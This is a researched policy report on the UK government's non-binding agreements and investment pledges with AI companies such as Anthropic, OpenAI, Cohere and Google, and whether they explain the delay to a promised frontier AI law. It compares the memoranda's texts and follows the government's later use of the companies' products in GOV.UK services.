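# AI companies' agreements and investment pledges with the UK government, and their effect on regulation

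## The agreements, the promised AI law and the question of leverage

In 2025 the UK government signed non-binding agreements with the AI developers Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google. That September it also announced about £31 billion of private technology investment, alongside a new technology partnership with the United States. The Labour Party had come to power in July 2024 promising a law on the companies that build the most powerful AI models, but ministers had not introduced one by early December 2026. Campaigners and ministers disagree about whether the agreements and investment are part of the reason.

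Most of the agreements are memorandums of understanding (MoUs), signed statements of shared intentions that create no legal obligations. The £31 billion consists of investment pledges, which are public statements by companies that they intend to spend a sum in the UK, whether or not a contract backs them. Neither the MoUs nor the pledges could compel a minister to drop a bill. If the deals affected regulation, it was because of what ministers hoped to gain from the companies or feared losing.

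### The parties

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed the agreements for the government. Peter Kyle led the department until September 2025, and Liz Kendall succeeded him. Its work later passed to a larger Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and by December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, was explaining the government's position on an AI law. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026.

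The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The previous Conservative government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It took its present name in February 2025, in the same announcement as the Anthropic agreement (ITPro, *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*). AISI relies on developers to voluntarily give it access to their models. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British regulation.

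Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are American frontier developers (companies that train frontier AI). Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, is also a frontier developer. Cohere is a smaller Canadian company that sells language models to businesses and governments, and a law aimed only at the most powerful models might not apply to it. Nscale is a British company that builds and runs data centres for AI. It signed none of the other four companies' agreements, but it joined OpenAI and the American chip designer Nvidia in Stargate UK, the best-known of the September 2025 projects.

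### What Labour promised in 2024

Kyle had described the law in February 2024, before the election. He said a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share testing data, according to the law firm Bird & Bird in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. He also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to the newsletter Transformer, which expected the result to resemble a formal version of companies' existing voluntary commitments.

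The manifesto chapter *Kickstart economic growth* committed Labour to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The same chapter promised support for the AI industry and fewer planning barriers to data centres. Labour entered office wanting both investment from these companies and a law to regulate them, and saw the two aims as compatible.

The wording softened almost at once. The King's Speech is the list of planned laws that ministers write and the monarch reads out at the start of a parliamentary session. In the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), delivered on 17 July, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" on developers of the most powerful models. The published text puts the names of planned bills in square brackets beside the relevant promises, but there is no bill name beside the sentence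 on AI. Reuters, in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024), noted that the government had stopped short of proposing specific laws, in a speech with more than 35 new bills. The agreements cannot explain the softer wording, because the first of them came nearly seven months later. Officials may simply have had nothing ready to draft.

The missing law is known as the frontier AI bill. Early on, Kyle described its main elements as compulsory sharing of test data and a legal basis for AISI.

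### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

In his first weeks in office Kyle commissioned the entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write a national plan for AI. The UK government published it in January 2025 as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Clifford wanted the government to invest in computing power, data and skills, to spread AI quickly through public services and business, and to build up British AI companies. He wrote that Britain "should be the best state partner to those building frontier AI". In return he expected economic benefits and some influence over the values, safety and governance of future AI.

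Several of his recommendations reappear in the later deals. He proposed AI Growth Zones, which the government designates for data centres and helps with planning and power. He called government purchasing power a "huge lever" for improving services and shaping markets. In the full text that DSIT published, he also warned against depending on a single supplier, but only for the hardware in publicly funded computing clusters. In the foreword, Kyle promised to work closely with the world's leading AI companies.

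The government endorsed the plan and renewed the 2024 promise. In the government response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), DSIT committed to consulting on legislation covering the critical risks of the next generation of the most powerful models, and to making AISI a statutory body. It gave spring 2025 as the date. DSIT justified the law partly as a source of "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth", so ministers were then presenting regulation as something investors would welcome. In the same response, DSIT counted more than £25 billion of private data centre investment announced since July 2024, all of it before any of the agreements.

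The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, expected the promised AI law to be narrow and light-touch, so that British regulation would not appear to inhibit AI development and investment. The political scientists Critch and Luke, in *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?*, found that AI was central to Labour's plans to grow the economy, modernise the state and save money. Those plans gave the government its own reasons to court the companies.

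### The deals and pledges in order

- 13 February 2025, Anthropic. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) concerns AI tools for online public services and continued research with AISI.
- 9 June 2025, Nvidia. The subject of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and NVIDIA on AI skills* (2025) is training.
- 16 June 2025 (date of publication), Cohere. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) ranges over public-sector tools, research fellowships, AI security and defence.
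- July 2025, Google. Google's cloud-computing business agreed to help replace old public-sector systems and train civil servants.
- 21 July 2025, OpenAI. Alongside public services and work with AISI, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) takes in infrastructure, including a possible role for OpenAI in AI Growth Zones.
- September 2025, the US government. The non-binding Tech Prosperity Deal, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and that of the UK, includes promotion of AI exports and cooperation between AISI and its American counterpart.
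- September 2025, company pledges. The total of about £31 billion includes Stargate UK, a data-centre project on pause since April 2026.
- 11 December 2025, Google DeepMind. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), AISI gets "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models.
- 8 June 2026 (date of publication), Cisco. The network-equipment maker promised more AI training in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Cisco on AI opportunities* (2026).

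Ministers also signed MoUs on skills with Nvidia and Cisco, whose main business is hardware. This suggests that they used MoUs as an ordinary tool of industrial policy and did not reserve them for companies that a frontier AI law would cover.

### What counts as leverage

A company has leverage over a government when it controls something ministers value, ministers believe they could lose it by regulating, and they decide differently for that reason. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what the same ministers would have decided without the deals.

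A minister might have different reasons for dropping a plan to make developers submit new models for testing before release. A developer may have persuaded her that the tests would miss the real dangers, in which case she would hold her new view even if the developer left the country. Or she may have thought testing rules premature from the day she took office, so she already agreed with the company and it changed nothing. She acts under leverage if she still thinks the rule wise but gives it up for fear that the developer will cancel a data centre. This does not require a threat, because ministers can work out for themselves what a company might do, and such unspoken influence leaves few documents behind.

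These distinctions are less clear in practice. When a company warns that a rule would make its project unprofitable, it may be giving the government accurate information, making a threat by exaggerating, or both. Regular meetings under a memorandum of understanding also give a company more chances to persuade. Companies depend on the government too, because it controls the planning permission, electricity connections, public contracts and public data they want.

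A deal could create leverage by way of investment, access to models or public services.

**Withdrawal of investment.** A company has the most leverage before it spends the money it has pledged. Once it has built a data centre, it cannot easily move it, and ministers have the stronger bargaining position. Ministers are under more pressure to keep investment they have publicly taken credit for, because losing it will be awkward. In December 2025, DSIT (2025) credited the Tech Prosperity Deal with helping to secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November alone. But companies also drop projects because of costs or changed plans, so a cancellation alone is poor evidence of a threat.

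**Control over access to models.** Concerns about access give ministers one reason to legislate and another to hold back. AISI needs to examine models, often before release, and a developer can withdraw this access while it is voluntary. A law of the kind Kyle described in 2024 would remove that option. But British businesses, public bodies and citizens also need to be able to use the models once they are on sale, and a law could make this harder, because a developer that dislikes the rules can release a model late in the UK or not at all.

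**Lock-in of public services.** Lock-in is dependence on a supplier that is difficult or expensive to replace. Staff learn one company's system and departments build software around it, so after some years a dispute with that company can put the service at risk. In *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government*, Engadget set out the argument that regulators who depend on OpenAI's tools may be more inclined to favour the company in policy decisions, but also pointed out that the agreement left ministers free to accept a rival offer from Anthropic. Dependence can begin before a company signs an MoU. According to *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US and China* (Jackson, 2025), the government's Humphrey tools for civil servants, launched in January 2025, already ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o six months before the company signed. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for the government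 website GOV.UK after the company had signed its MoU, and Anthropic describes the work as building on that agreement. Lock-in takes time to develop, so it could explain a reluctance to regulate in 2026 much better than one in early 2025.

### Four accounts of the missing law

In its petition *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026), the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, wrote that Starmer "succumbed to pressure from Big Tech" and put growth ahead of rights. The petition offers no evidence of how the pressure worked. DESIblitz (2025) reported that critics of the July 2025 Google partnership called it "dangerously naive" and warned that relying on private technology firms could make those firms harder for politicians to regulate. If the critics are right, ministers' interest in a law should fall after the signings and pledges, and papers or testimony should connect the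 retreat to something a company might withhold. Changes to the planned rules should follow what the signatories asked for, and comparable governments without such deals should have moved faster. If the retreat was complete before February 2025, that would be strong evidence against the agreements having caused it.

Ministers describe the agreements as voluntary arrangements for growth and better public services. They are right about the legal status of the memoranda with Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are all expressly voluntary and not legally binding, and all leave future procurement open. OpenAI (2025) also presented its deal as help with the goals of the Action Plan. If the ministers' view is correct, the deals should have produced working tools, joint research and buildings, and companies without a memorandum should win government contracts on the same terms as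 companies with one. Ministers should have shown a preference for growth before the first agreement was signed, as the manifesto and the Action Plan confirm. They should also be willing to regulate a signatory when they see a need. However, a document with no legal force can still create expectations, so the disclaimers are weaker evidence for this view than ministers suggest.

Other explanations involve Washington, copyright and turnover in the Cabinet. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence". Hours later Burnham called there for global standards on frontier AI, and Hits Radio, in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, described the two leaders as on a collision course. On copyright, the creative industries and the AI companies disagree over the terms on which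 developers may train models on other people's books, music and films, and any AI bill would give Parliament a chance to reopen the dispute. The ministers responsible have also changed. Kyle signed the agreements of February and July 2025, Kendall signed the one in December, and Reynolds was answering for the policy a year later. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

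If these causes explain the delay, the bill's timetable should slip after events in Washington, developments in the copyright dispute or a reshuffle, regardless of when the MoUs were signed. But dates alone cannot fully separate this explanation from the critics' case, because American officials may press London on behalf of American companies, and the companies are a party to the copyright dispute.

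Reynolds gave a different reason in a BBC interview in early December 2026. He argued that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, and that an effective law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he also rejected compulsory outside testing before release and said that Britain depends on the most advanced systems built in the United States. Concern about dependence can also lead to a different conclusion. *Andy Burnham needs a 'sovereign and safe AI' policy* (Coleman, 2026) urged Labour to champion safe, British-controlled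 AI to gain the country influence. The government has taken some steps in that direction, including a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies (*AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*).

On Reynolds's argument, companies do have a form of leverage, since ministers hold back for fear of losing something that companies control. But that fear would exist without any MoU or data centre. If the argument is right, ministers would be as wary of regulating a frontier developer that signed nothing as one that signed, and governments elsewhere that rely on American models would hesitate in much the same way. They would also talk more about access than about investment. The pause of Stargate UK in April 2026 offers a further test. If the promise of that project had been holding the bill back, the pause should have made ministers freer to legislate, unless they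 still hoped to win the project back. If dependence on foreign models was the reason, the pause should have made no difference.

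## What the agreements with AI companies say

The clearest evidence of a deal over regulation would be a clause in an agreement the companies signed. DSIT has published its memoranda with Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each of which is under 1,000 words. Google's cloud-computing business made a separate arrangement with the government in July 2025, but ministers appear to have released only a press notice and a speech about it.

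### The disclaimer in every memorandum

All four memoranda contain much the same disclaimer. In Anthropic's, DSIT and the company call the memorandum "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", and say it does not affect future government decisions about what to buy and from whom.

The memoranda are not legally binding, so neither side can enforce them in court. For example, DSIT could not sue OpenAI for withholding technical information, and OpenAI could not sue DSIT over a new law on frontier developers. The wording on binding agreements leaves any existing contracts between the company and the government unchanged. The procurement sentence means that a signatory has no claim to future contracts and its rivals can still compete for them. DSIT drafted that sentence loosely. The Anthropic and OpenAI texts use the phrase "does not prejudice against" procurement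 decisions, and the Cohere text omits "against", though the meaning is presumably the same.

The disclaimer frees the companies as well as ministers. AISI's access to models is still voluntary, so the memoranda could replace the frontier AI bill only if ministers trusted the companies to keep cooperating without a law.

### Anthropic, February 2025

Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first memorandum on 13 February 2025. Its main subject is online public services, where DSIT and Anthropic "are collaborating to explore the potential" of advanced AI tools. The wording is firmer on security, where Anthropic and AISI "will continue" their existing research into the capabilities and risks of AI systems.

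The rest of the memorandum is more tentative. The parties intend to deepen their partnership by "exploring additional opportunities" in scientific research, in the supply chain for advanced AI and in support for start-ups and universities. They also plan to use Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models at work. Anthropic said in its announcement that the index draws on anonymised conversations with Claude. Anthropic had already released the index, which is its most specific offer in the memorandum.

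The government offers even less. The memorandum describes Britain's "R&D and data assets" as strengths that joint scientific work could build on, but gives Anthropic no right to use any dataset. The government also promises to put public needs, privacy and trust first when it designs AI services, though this is a promise to citizens more than to the company. Anthropic did gain a working relationship with the department responsible for GOV.UK and a Cabinet minister's public endorsement, both of which are useful to a company that wants to sell to governments.

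Both sides publicly described the agreement in stronger terms than the memorandum uses. Anthropic announced that the work would focus on Claude, a product the memorandum doesn't mention. It also expected the collaboration to "establish" best practices for using frontier AI in the public sector, while the memorandum aims only to "advance" them. Those practices are the closest the memorandum comes to regulation, and they cover how public bodies use AI rather than developers' obligations to the public.

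In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government credited the agreement to its new Sovereign AI unit and said it would seek more agreements with leading AI companies. Ministers were looking for signatories from the start, which fits the view that they had their own reasons for wanting these deals.

### Cohere, June 2025

DSIT published the Cohere memorandum on 16 June 2025, without naming any signatories. The two sides "will partner to explore" AI tools that could help civil servants with administration and data analysis. Later work "may involve" the Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, and the Incubator for AI, an in-house team that builds software for departments.

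Cohere's clearest promise is to support two DSIT fellowship programmes: AI Pioneer, which trains researchers from other fields to use AI, and AI Global, which enables AI researchers from overseas to work in the UK. Cohere will give the fellows its latest models and expert help. DSIT names no budget, number of fellows or start date. The government offers Cohere possible pilot projects and contact with the officials who would run them.

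The wording on security is weaker than in the Anthropic text. Joint work "may include exploring research collaborations" with AISI, which does not commit the parties to any joint research. The parties also plan to advance "best practices, and standards in AI security". Governments sometimes write technical standards into law later, so a company could influence future rules this way, though the process is slow and also open to companies that sign no agreement.

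The section on defence has the only passage in the four memoranda that links a company to policymaking. Cohere and the government will explore the adoption of AI in defence, which "might include" training and "informing the development of policy positions". The memorandum does not specify whose positions, or who would inform whom, but the context suggests policy on how the armed forces use AI. The frontier AI bill might not cover Cohere anyway, so the passage is poor evidence that companies influenced the bill. It does show that DSIT was willing to put in writing that a supplier might help shape policy in an area where the supplier hoped to do business.

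### OpenAI, July 2025

The OpenAI memorandum of 21 July 2025, which Kyle signed with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, covers more areas than the two before it. DSIT and OpenAI "will collaborate to identify opportunities" to use advanced models in government and business. The work "may include" projects in justice, defence and security, and education technology, as well as exploring how public bodies can use AI "in line with the UK's safety standards and guidelines". The memorandum takes those standards as given and does not discuss changing them.

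On infrastructure, OpenAI "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes" to deliver the priorities of the AI Opportunities Action Plan. This "may include exploring OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones". The parties name no site, amount of computing power or sum of money, but a place in a Growth Zone is probably the most valuable thing the government puts forward in any of the memoranda. Possible new work with AISI includes a programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research and developing safeguards.

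DSIT and OpenAI also present the partnership as support for "sovereign AI", a phrase that usually suggests national control. They describe it in the memorandum as Britain continuing to drive important research and taking an active part in developing the technology. An American supplier can help with both without giving up any control. Kirkwood (2025), in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, found it ironic that the government planned to build sovereign AI with an American company's technology.

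The press release again went further than the signed text. DSIT's headline was *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, but the memorandum does not include an office expansion. OpenAI said it had confirmed the expansion "alongside" the agreement. DSIT also announced that OpenAI would share more technical information with AISI, although the signed text uses only the words "may include". In its own, more precise summary, OpenAI said it had made "non-binding commitments to explore" various kinds of work.

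Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, called the agreement "very thin on detail" and asked which public data OpenAI would be able to use for training, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal*. Computing also pointed out that the agreement had no performance measures by which to judge its success. DSIT replied that the partnership gave OpenAI no access to government datasets. In September, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) told Parliament in the written answer *OpenAI* that the memorandum neither granted access to public data nor committed the government to any spending. The published text confirms both points, and it is short on detail, as Onwurah complained.

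### The Google Cloud arrangement, July 2025

Kyle announced the arrangement at Google Cloud's London conference on 9 July 2025. In *Peter Kyle's speech at Google Cloud Summit London* (2025), he praised Google's foresight "in signing this key agreement", so a document probably exists. DSIT's press release, *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of 'ball and chain' legacy* (2025), does not link to one. Google Cloud published the same announcement on its own site as *New Google Partnership Will Help Rid Taxpayer of Ball and Chain Legacy* (2025).

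Later answers to Parliament did not include the text of the partnership. In the written answer *Google*, Jones (2025) responded to a peer's question about the partnership's transparency by pointing to data protection law, government security policies and Parliament's existing committees. In the written answer *Government Departments*, Narayan (2026) listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Cohere and Anthropic as the companies that had signed AI-related memoranda. He did not mention Google Cloud, which suggests that the government puts the July arrangement in a different category. The July arrangement is also separate from a 2020 memorandum between Google Cloud and the government's central buying agency, which aimed to make cloud services cheaper for public bodies (Google Cloud, 2020).

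The trade publication The Stack pressed the government to explain what it had agreed. A spokesperson replied that the partnership "defines how we will work together going forward" but includes no specific commercial agreement and "sits outside of the Procurement Act", the law on public purchasing. Any resulting contract would have to comply with the Act. According to Kirkwood, a government source told The Guardian that ministers had not invited competing bids because no money was changing hands.

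According to the press release, Google Cloud has agreed to provide technical support to public bodies replacing old computer systems. It will also "explore the potential development" of a single platform for monitoring cyber-attacks across government, and work with officials to explore uses of quantum computing. Google DeepMind will share expertise with government technical staff. DSIT gave no price, list of systems or timetable for any of this.

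The best-known figure is 100,000 civil servants trained by 2030. DSIT wrote that Google Cloud "will aim to upskill up to 100,000", which makes the number the upper limit of an aim. Further down, the same release gives the target as "tens of thousands", through a programme "proposed to run in parallel to the partnership", so the training was strictly a proposal outside the arrangement. The Stack established that it would be free, online and voluntary, with tailored material on a learning platform that Google already offered. Computer Weekly's *UK government signs deal with Google Cloud to upskill 100,000 civil servants* reported that Google "will train" that number as part of the agreement and would have the task of creating the cyber security platform, although the training was only an aim and the platform only a possibility.

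Kyle gave a larger figure in his speech, saying that the partnership "could see Google invest hundreds of millions of pounds" in public-sector technology. DSIT left that estimate out of its press release. He also came closer than any of the published memoranda to describing an exchange. He asked big technology companies for their best ideas, technology and prices, and added: "In return, you'll get access to the biggest client in the country." The government spokesperson put it more mildly to The Stack, saying that Google's status as a strategic partner gives it "a visible position in the public sector market" and that government gains more choice among suppliers. That visibility was valuable to Google, which had won about £1 million of work under one recent government cloud-buying scheme, against £365 million for Amazon, according to The Stack.

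Kyle described a trade of better prices and free help for a chance at public contracts. Neither the speech nor the press release includes AI regulation in that trade. In the December written answer *Internet*, Lloyd (2025) told Parliament that the partnership was still "at an early stage" and defended it as a way to increase competition among cloud suppliers.

### Google DeepMind, December 2025

Liz Kendall and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, signed a longer and more definite memorandum, which DSIT published on 11 December 2025. British scientists "will receive priority access" to the company's AI tools for research, including AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA, and WeatherNext, which forecasts weather. The two sides had not yet decided who would have priority or what it would mean. The government said in its press release, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth as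 Google DeepMind backs UK*, that they would "now work together to determine priority access".

Google DeepMind's promises on public services are looser. It "may offer engineering expertise" to departments, and with Google Cloud it "will explore" a version of its Gemini model for government. It "will seek to develop" another version based on the national curriculum for England. The government again commits to little, but it will work with the company to identify which scientific datasets to prepare for use by AI. The agreement gives fusion energy as an example.

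For AISI, this is the strongest of the four texts. Google DeepMind is to give AISI priority access to its frontier models and exchange information about signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. The parties do not specify whether the access covers models before release, how much time AISI will have, or whether it may publish what it finds. Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company had already worked with AISI since November 2023 to test its most capable models. The memorandum was signed two years later, so the government cannot have gained that earlier access by signing it.

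AISI and Google DeepMind signed a second memorandum, on research, at the same time. Isaac and Larter said it provides for shared access to the company's models, data and ideas, and for joint publications. The teams would study how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and whether models can harm people's wellbeing while following instructions correctly. They would also use simulated work tasks to help predict effects on jobs. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* gives a shorter account. Neither announcement includes the text of the research memorandum.

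The general terms of the main memorandum are much more extensive than the earlier one-paragraph disclaimers. The agreement lasts 36 months and creates no financial commitments. Taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google DeepMind or its affiliates in competing for contracts, and neither side intends to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in procurement. The parties may not process personal data without a separate agreement. The formal party is Google LLC in California, so the procurement terms cover Google's cloud business as well as the London laboratory. DSIT may have wanted tighter wording after the complaints about the July arrangement, or Google's lawyers may have asked for it.

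Google DeepMind also declares its support for the goals and implementation of the UK government's Tech Prosperity Deal with the US government. The other three memoranda came before that deal, so they could not have mentioned it. Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* that they hoped the partnership would be "a blueprint for other countries".

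As with OpenAI, the government presented the memorandum and the company's investment to the public as one package, even though the documents kept them separate. The press release opens with Google DeepMind's first automated laboratory in the UK and mentions a £5 billion Google investment from September. The memorandum contains no investment figure and refers only to supporting the launch of automated laboratories in general. Lloyd (2025) later clarified in the written answer *Google* that the laboratory was an independent project, which Google DeepMind funded entirely and the government had no part in running.

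### The texts side by side

The table compares the four published memoranda. It leaves out Google Cloud because a press release is not an agreed text.

| | Anthropic | Cohere | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore tools for finding government services online | Explore tools for civil servants, with possible pilots | Identify uses across government, possibly including justice and defence | Explore Gemini for departments; seek to develop a version for schools |
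| Infrastructure | Explore ways to secure the AI supply chain | None | Identify ways to deliver Action Plan priorities; possible role in AI Growth Zones | Support for automated laboratories; no data centres |
| Security research with AISI | Existing research continues | Possible collaboration | Possible expansion, including a programme to share technical information | Joint research and priority access to frontier models |
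| Economic data | Anthropic's Economic Index | None | None | Information on AI's economic effects |
| Regulation | None | No AI law; possible work on defence "policy positions" | No AI law; public-sector use in line with existing safety standards | No AI law; existing procurement and data protection law applies |
| Legal force | Non-binding, no end date | Non-binding, no end date | Non-binding, no end date | Non-binding, 36 months |

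Memoranda with companies that have less at stake in a frontier AI law are much the same. Nvidia signed a memorandum on skills and, on 9 June 2025, another on telecommunications research. In the second, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI and Advanced Connectivity* (2025), Nvidia "intends to" give British universities access to its tools for research on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. DSIT intends to bring researchers together with Nvidia and to strengthen the UK's influence in the bodies that set international technical standards. The parties left resources and timelines to later agreements.

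The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), an agreement with a company that makes AI voices, repeats a sentence about AI's transformative potential from the OpenAI text almost word for word, and its disclaimer is nearly identical to Cohere's. The shared wording suggests that DSIT was still working from a template a year later. The memorandum's subjects include accessible public services and research with AISI on whether people can recognise artificial voices.

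None of the six texts requires either side to spend a specific sum. ElevenLabs promises to "continue to invest" in the UK but gives no amount. None of the texts sets a deadline for a piece of work, and the 36 months in the Google DeepMind memorandum is only the length of the agreement. The government does not promise in any of them to introduce, delay, weaken or drop a law, or to consult a company before legislating, and no term makes a company's cooperation depend on government policy.

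In March 2026 an MP asked whether DSIT had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) did not name any. He referred the MP to the published memoranda for "full details" and gave examples of work under way, including Anthropic's assistant for GOV.UK. The same month, UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that DSIT had admitted running no trials under the OpenAI memorandum.

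### Whether a bargain could exist outside the texts

The published memoranda do not offer lighter regulation in exchange for investment, model access or public services. They are much weaker evidence against an unwritten exchange, because the text would have been the same whether or not ministers had agreed to one. A minister cannot bind Parliament by signing a memorandum, so a written promise not to legislate would have had no legal force and would have been embarrassing once published.

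Kirkwood warned in July 2025 that "future AI legislation could potentially be traded away" as the government tried to keep the Trump administration's favour, and that regulation was unlikely if ministers let OpenAI direct their AI strategy. The memorandum contains no clause to that effect, but this does not refute her because her argument did not rely on one. Her prediction still needs other evidence, such as a change in the bill's timetable or a record of what officials discussed.

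The weak terms undermine one version of the critics' case, that the agreements themselves gave companies leverage over the government. A company that has promised only to explore something has little to withdraw. OpenAI's memorandum did not commit it to any office, contract or funding, so OpenAI could have abandoned the memorandum without withdrawing any of them. Losing AISI's access to models would be more serious, but companies were granting that access before they signed and could have withdrawn it without a memorandum. If the companies had leverage, most of it came from their models and investment.

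The wording of the Google Cloud agreement and of the research memorandum between AISI and Google DeepMind is not public. Nothing in the descriptions of either suggests a term about legislation. Narayan's reference to "full details" covered the three main memoranda and was an answer about deliverables, so it does not show whether the companies and the government had other understandings.

Most contact between the government and the companies took place in meetings. In the Google Cloud speech, Kyle responded to the charge that he was too close to the industry by saying he had met technology companies 28 times in six months. He described this as around twice a week, but it is about once a week. He refused to apologise, saying that meeting them was part of the job. Minutes or correspondence from those meetings could show whether anyone linked the AI bill to a company's plans.

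## Government use of the companies' products after signing

The memoranda committed neither side to much, so their practical effect depends on what officials did afterwards. By mid-2026 the government had used or tested products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of that use began before the companies signed anything, and the best-known new project was an unpaid pilot.

### Anthropic and the GOV.UK assistant

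Less than six weeks after Kyle signed the memorandum with Anthropic, DSIT began looking for a company to build an AI agent for GOV.UK, software that would carry out tasks for users as well as answer their questions. DSIT's *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025), a market notice published on 25 March, describes a project in three phases. In the Scan phase, officials had already been learning what the technology could do through "two-way partnerships" with AI companies. A Pilot phase in 2025/26 would test an agent that advised people aged 16 to 34 on education, apprenticeships and careers. If that worked, a Scale phase in 2026/27 would extend the service to everyone.

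DSIT wanted companies with their own large language models. It told consultancies and firms that install or license other companies' AI that the first tenders would not be relevant to them unless they joined another bidder. The likely candidates were therefore mostly frontier developers, the companies that the promised AI law was meant to regulate.

DSIT published the tender, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), on 18 August as an open competition with an estimated value of £0. Companies had until 12 September to bid. The contract would run from October 2025 to October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027, and the agent would first help people entering or returning to work. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, reported in *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025) that the winner would work unpaid for 12 months, with a "clear pathway to production deployment",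 and that DSIT would probably buy specialist services from other companies through separate paid contracts. techUK acknowledged that the lack of payment limited who could take part.

DSIT later selected Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK. This is very probably the project in the tender, because the customer, technology and focus on job seekers match, although Anthropic's announcement does not mention the tender. As of March 2026, DSIT's public list of notices for the procurement showed no award notice after the August tender, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies bid or why Anthropic won. The only published value is the £0 in the tender. In January 2026 DSIT awarded a different company, Mthree, a £99,000 contract for nine weeks of cloud engineering on an initiative called GOV.UK Agents (DSIT, 2026). This may be one of the paid side contracts that techUK expected,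 but the connection is unconfirmed.

The assistant runs on Claude. According to Anthropic, it gives job seekers careers advice, directs them to training and support, and remembers earlier conversations. Users can control what it remembers or opt out. Anthropic's engineers work alongside civil servants at the Government Digital Service (GDS), with the aim that the government will eventually maintain the system itself. That would make GDS less dependent on Anthropic's staff, but the system would still need Claude or a substitute.

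DSIT does not appear to have published any results or evaluation of the pilot. In March 2026 an MP asked how the pilot had affected user satisfaction, call centre volumes and the accuracy of information. Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, gave no figures in his written answer. He said that the pilot "will be concluding soon" and that an evaluation would follow.

It is unclear whether the memorandum helped Anthropic win the work. The company describes the assistant as "one of the first major outcomes" of its collaboration with DSIT since signing, while the memorandum says that it does not affect procurement. Both statements may be accurate. Anthropic had months of contact with the department before the tender, which is useful to any bidder, but other companies also took part in the Scan phase and anyone could enter the competition.

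### GOV.UK Chat and a change of supplier

The Government Digital Service (GDS) has published much more about GOV.UK Chat, a separate assistant that civil servants built. It answers questions using only the guidance on GOV.UK. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two public pilots, one on the web with 10,136 users and one in the GOV.UK app with 641. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, as judged by subject experts and automated tools. None of the 508 attempts to trick the assistant into giving inappropriate answers succeeded. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, which was slower than GDS wanted. In a survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied, but GDS seems to have based those percentages on only 45 responses.

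The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the tests had given the team enough confidence to begin opening the assistant to more people. The team planned to start with all users of the app and to test versions for the website later in the year.

GDS changed its AI supplier. Lloyd (2025), in *Electronic Government*, told Parliament that the team had tested OpenAI's models in earlier versions and was now evaluating Claude. She said the choice of model depended on performance, security, data protection, cost and government standards. GDS has since adopted Claude for the latest version. Its lead product manager told a reader of the Government Digital Service blog that the team had also tested open-source models and kept its choice "under regular review".

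OpenAI had signed its memorandum three months before Lloyd's answer, but this did not secure it a place in the government's most prominent chatbot. The switch is good evidence that GDS could still replace a model when it preferred another, but weaker evidence that companies without a memorandum compete on equal terms, because the new model also came from a signatory.

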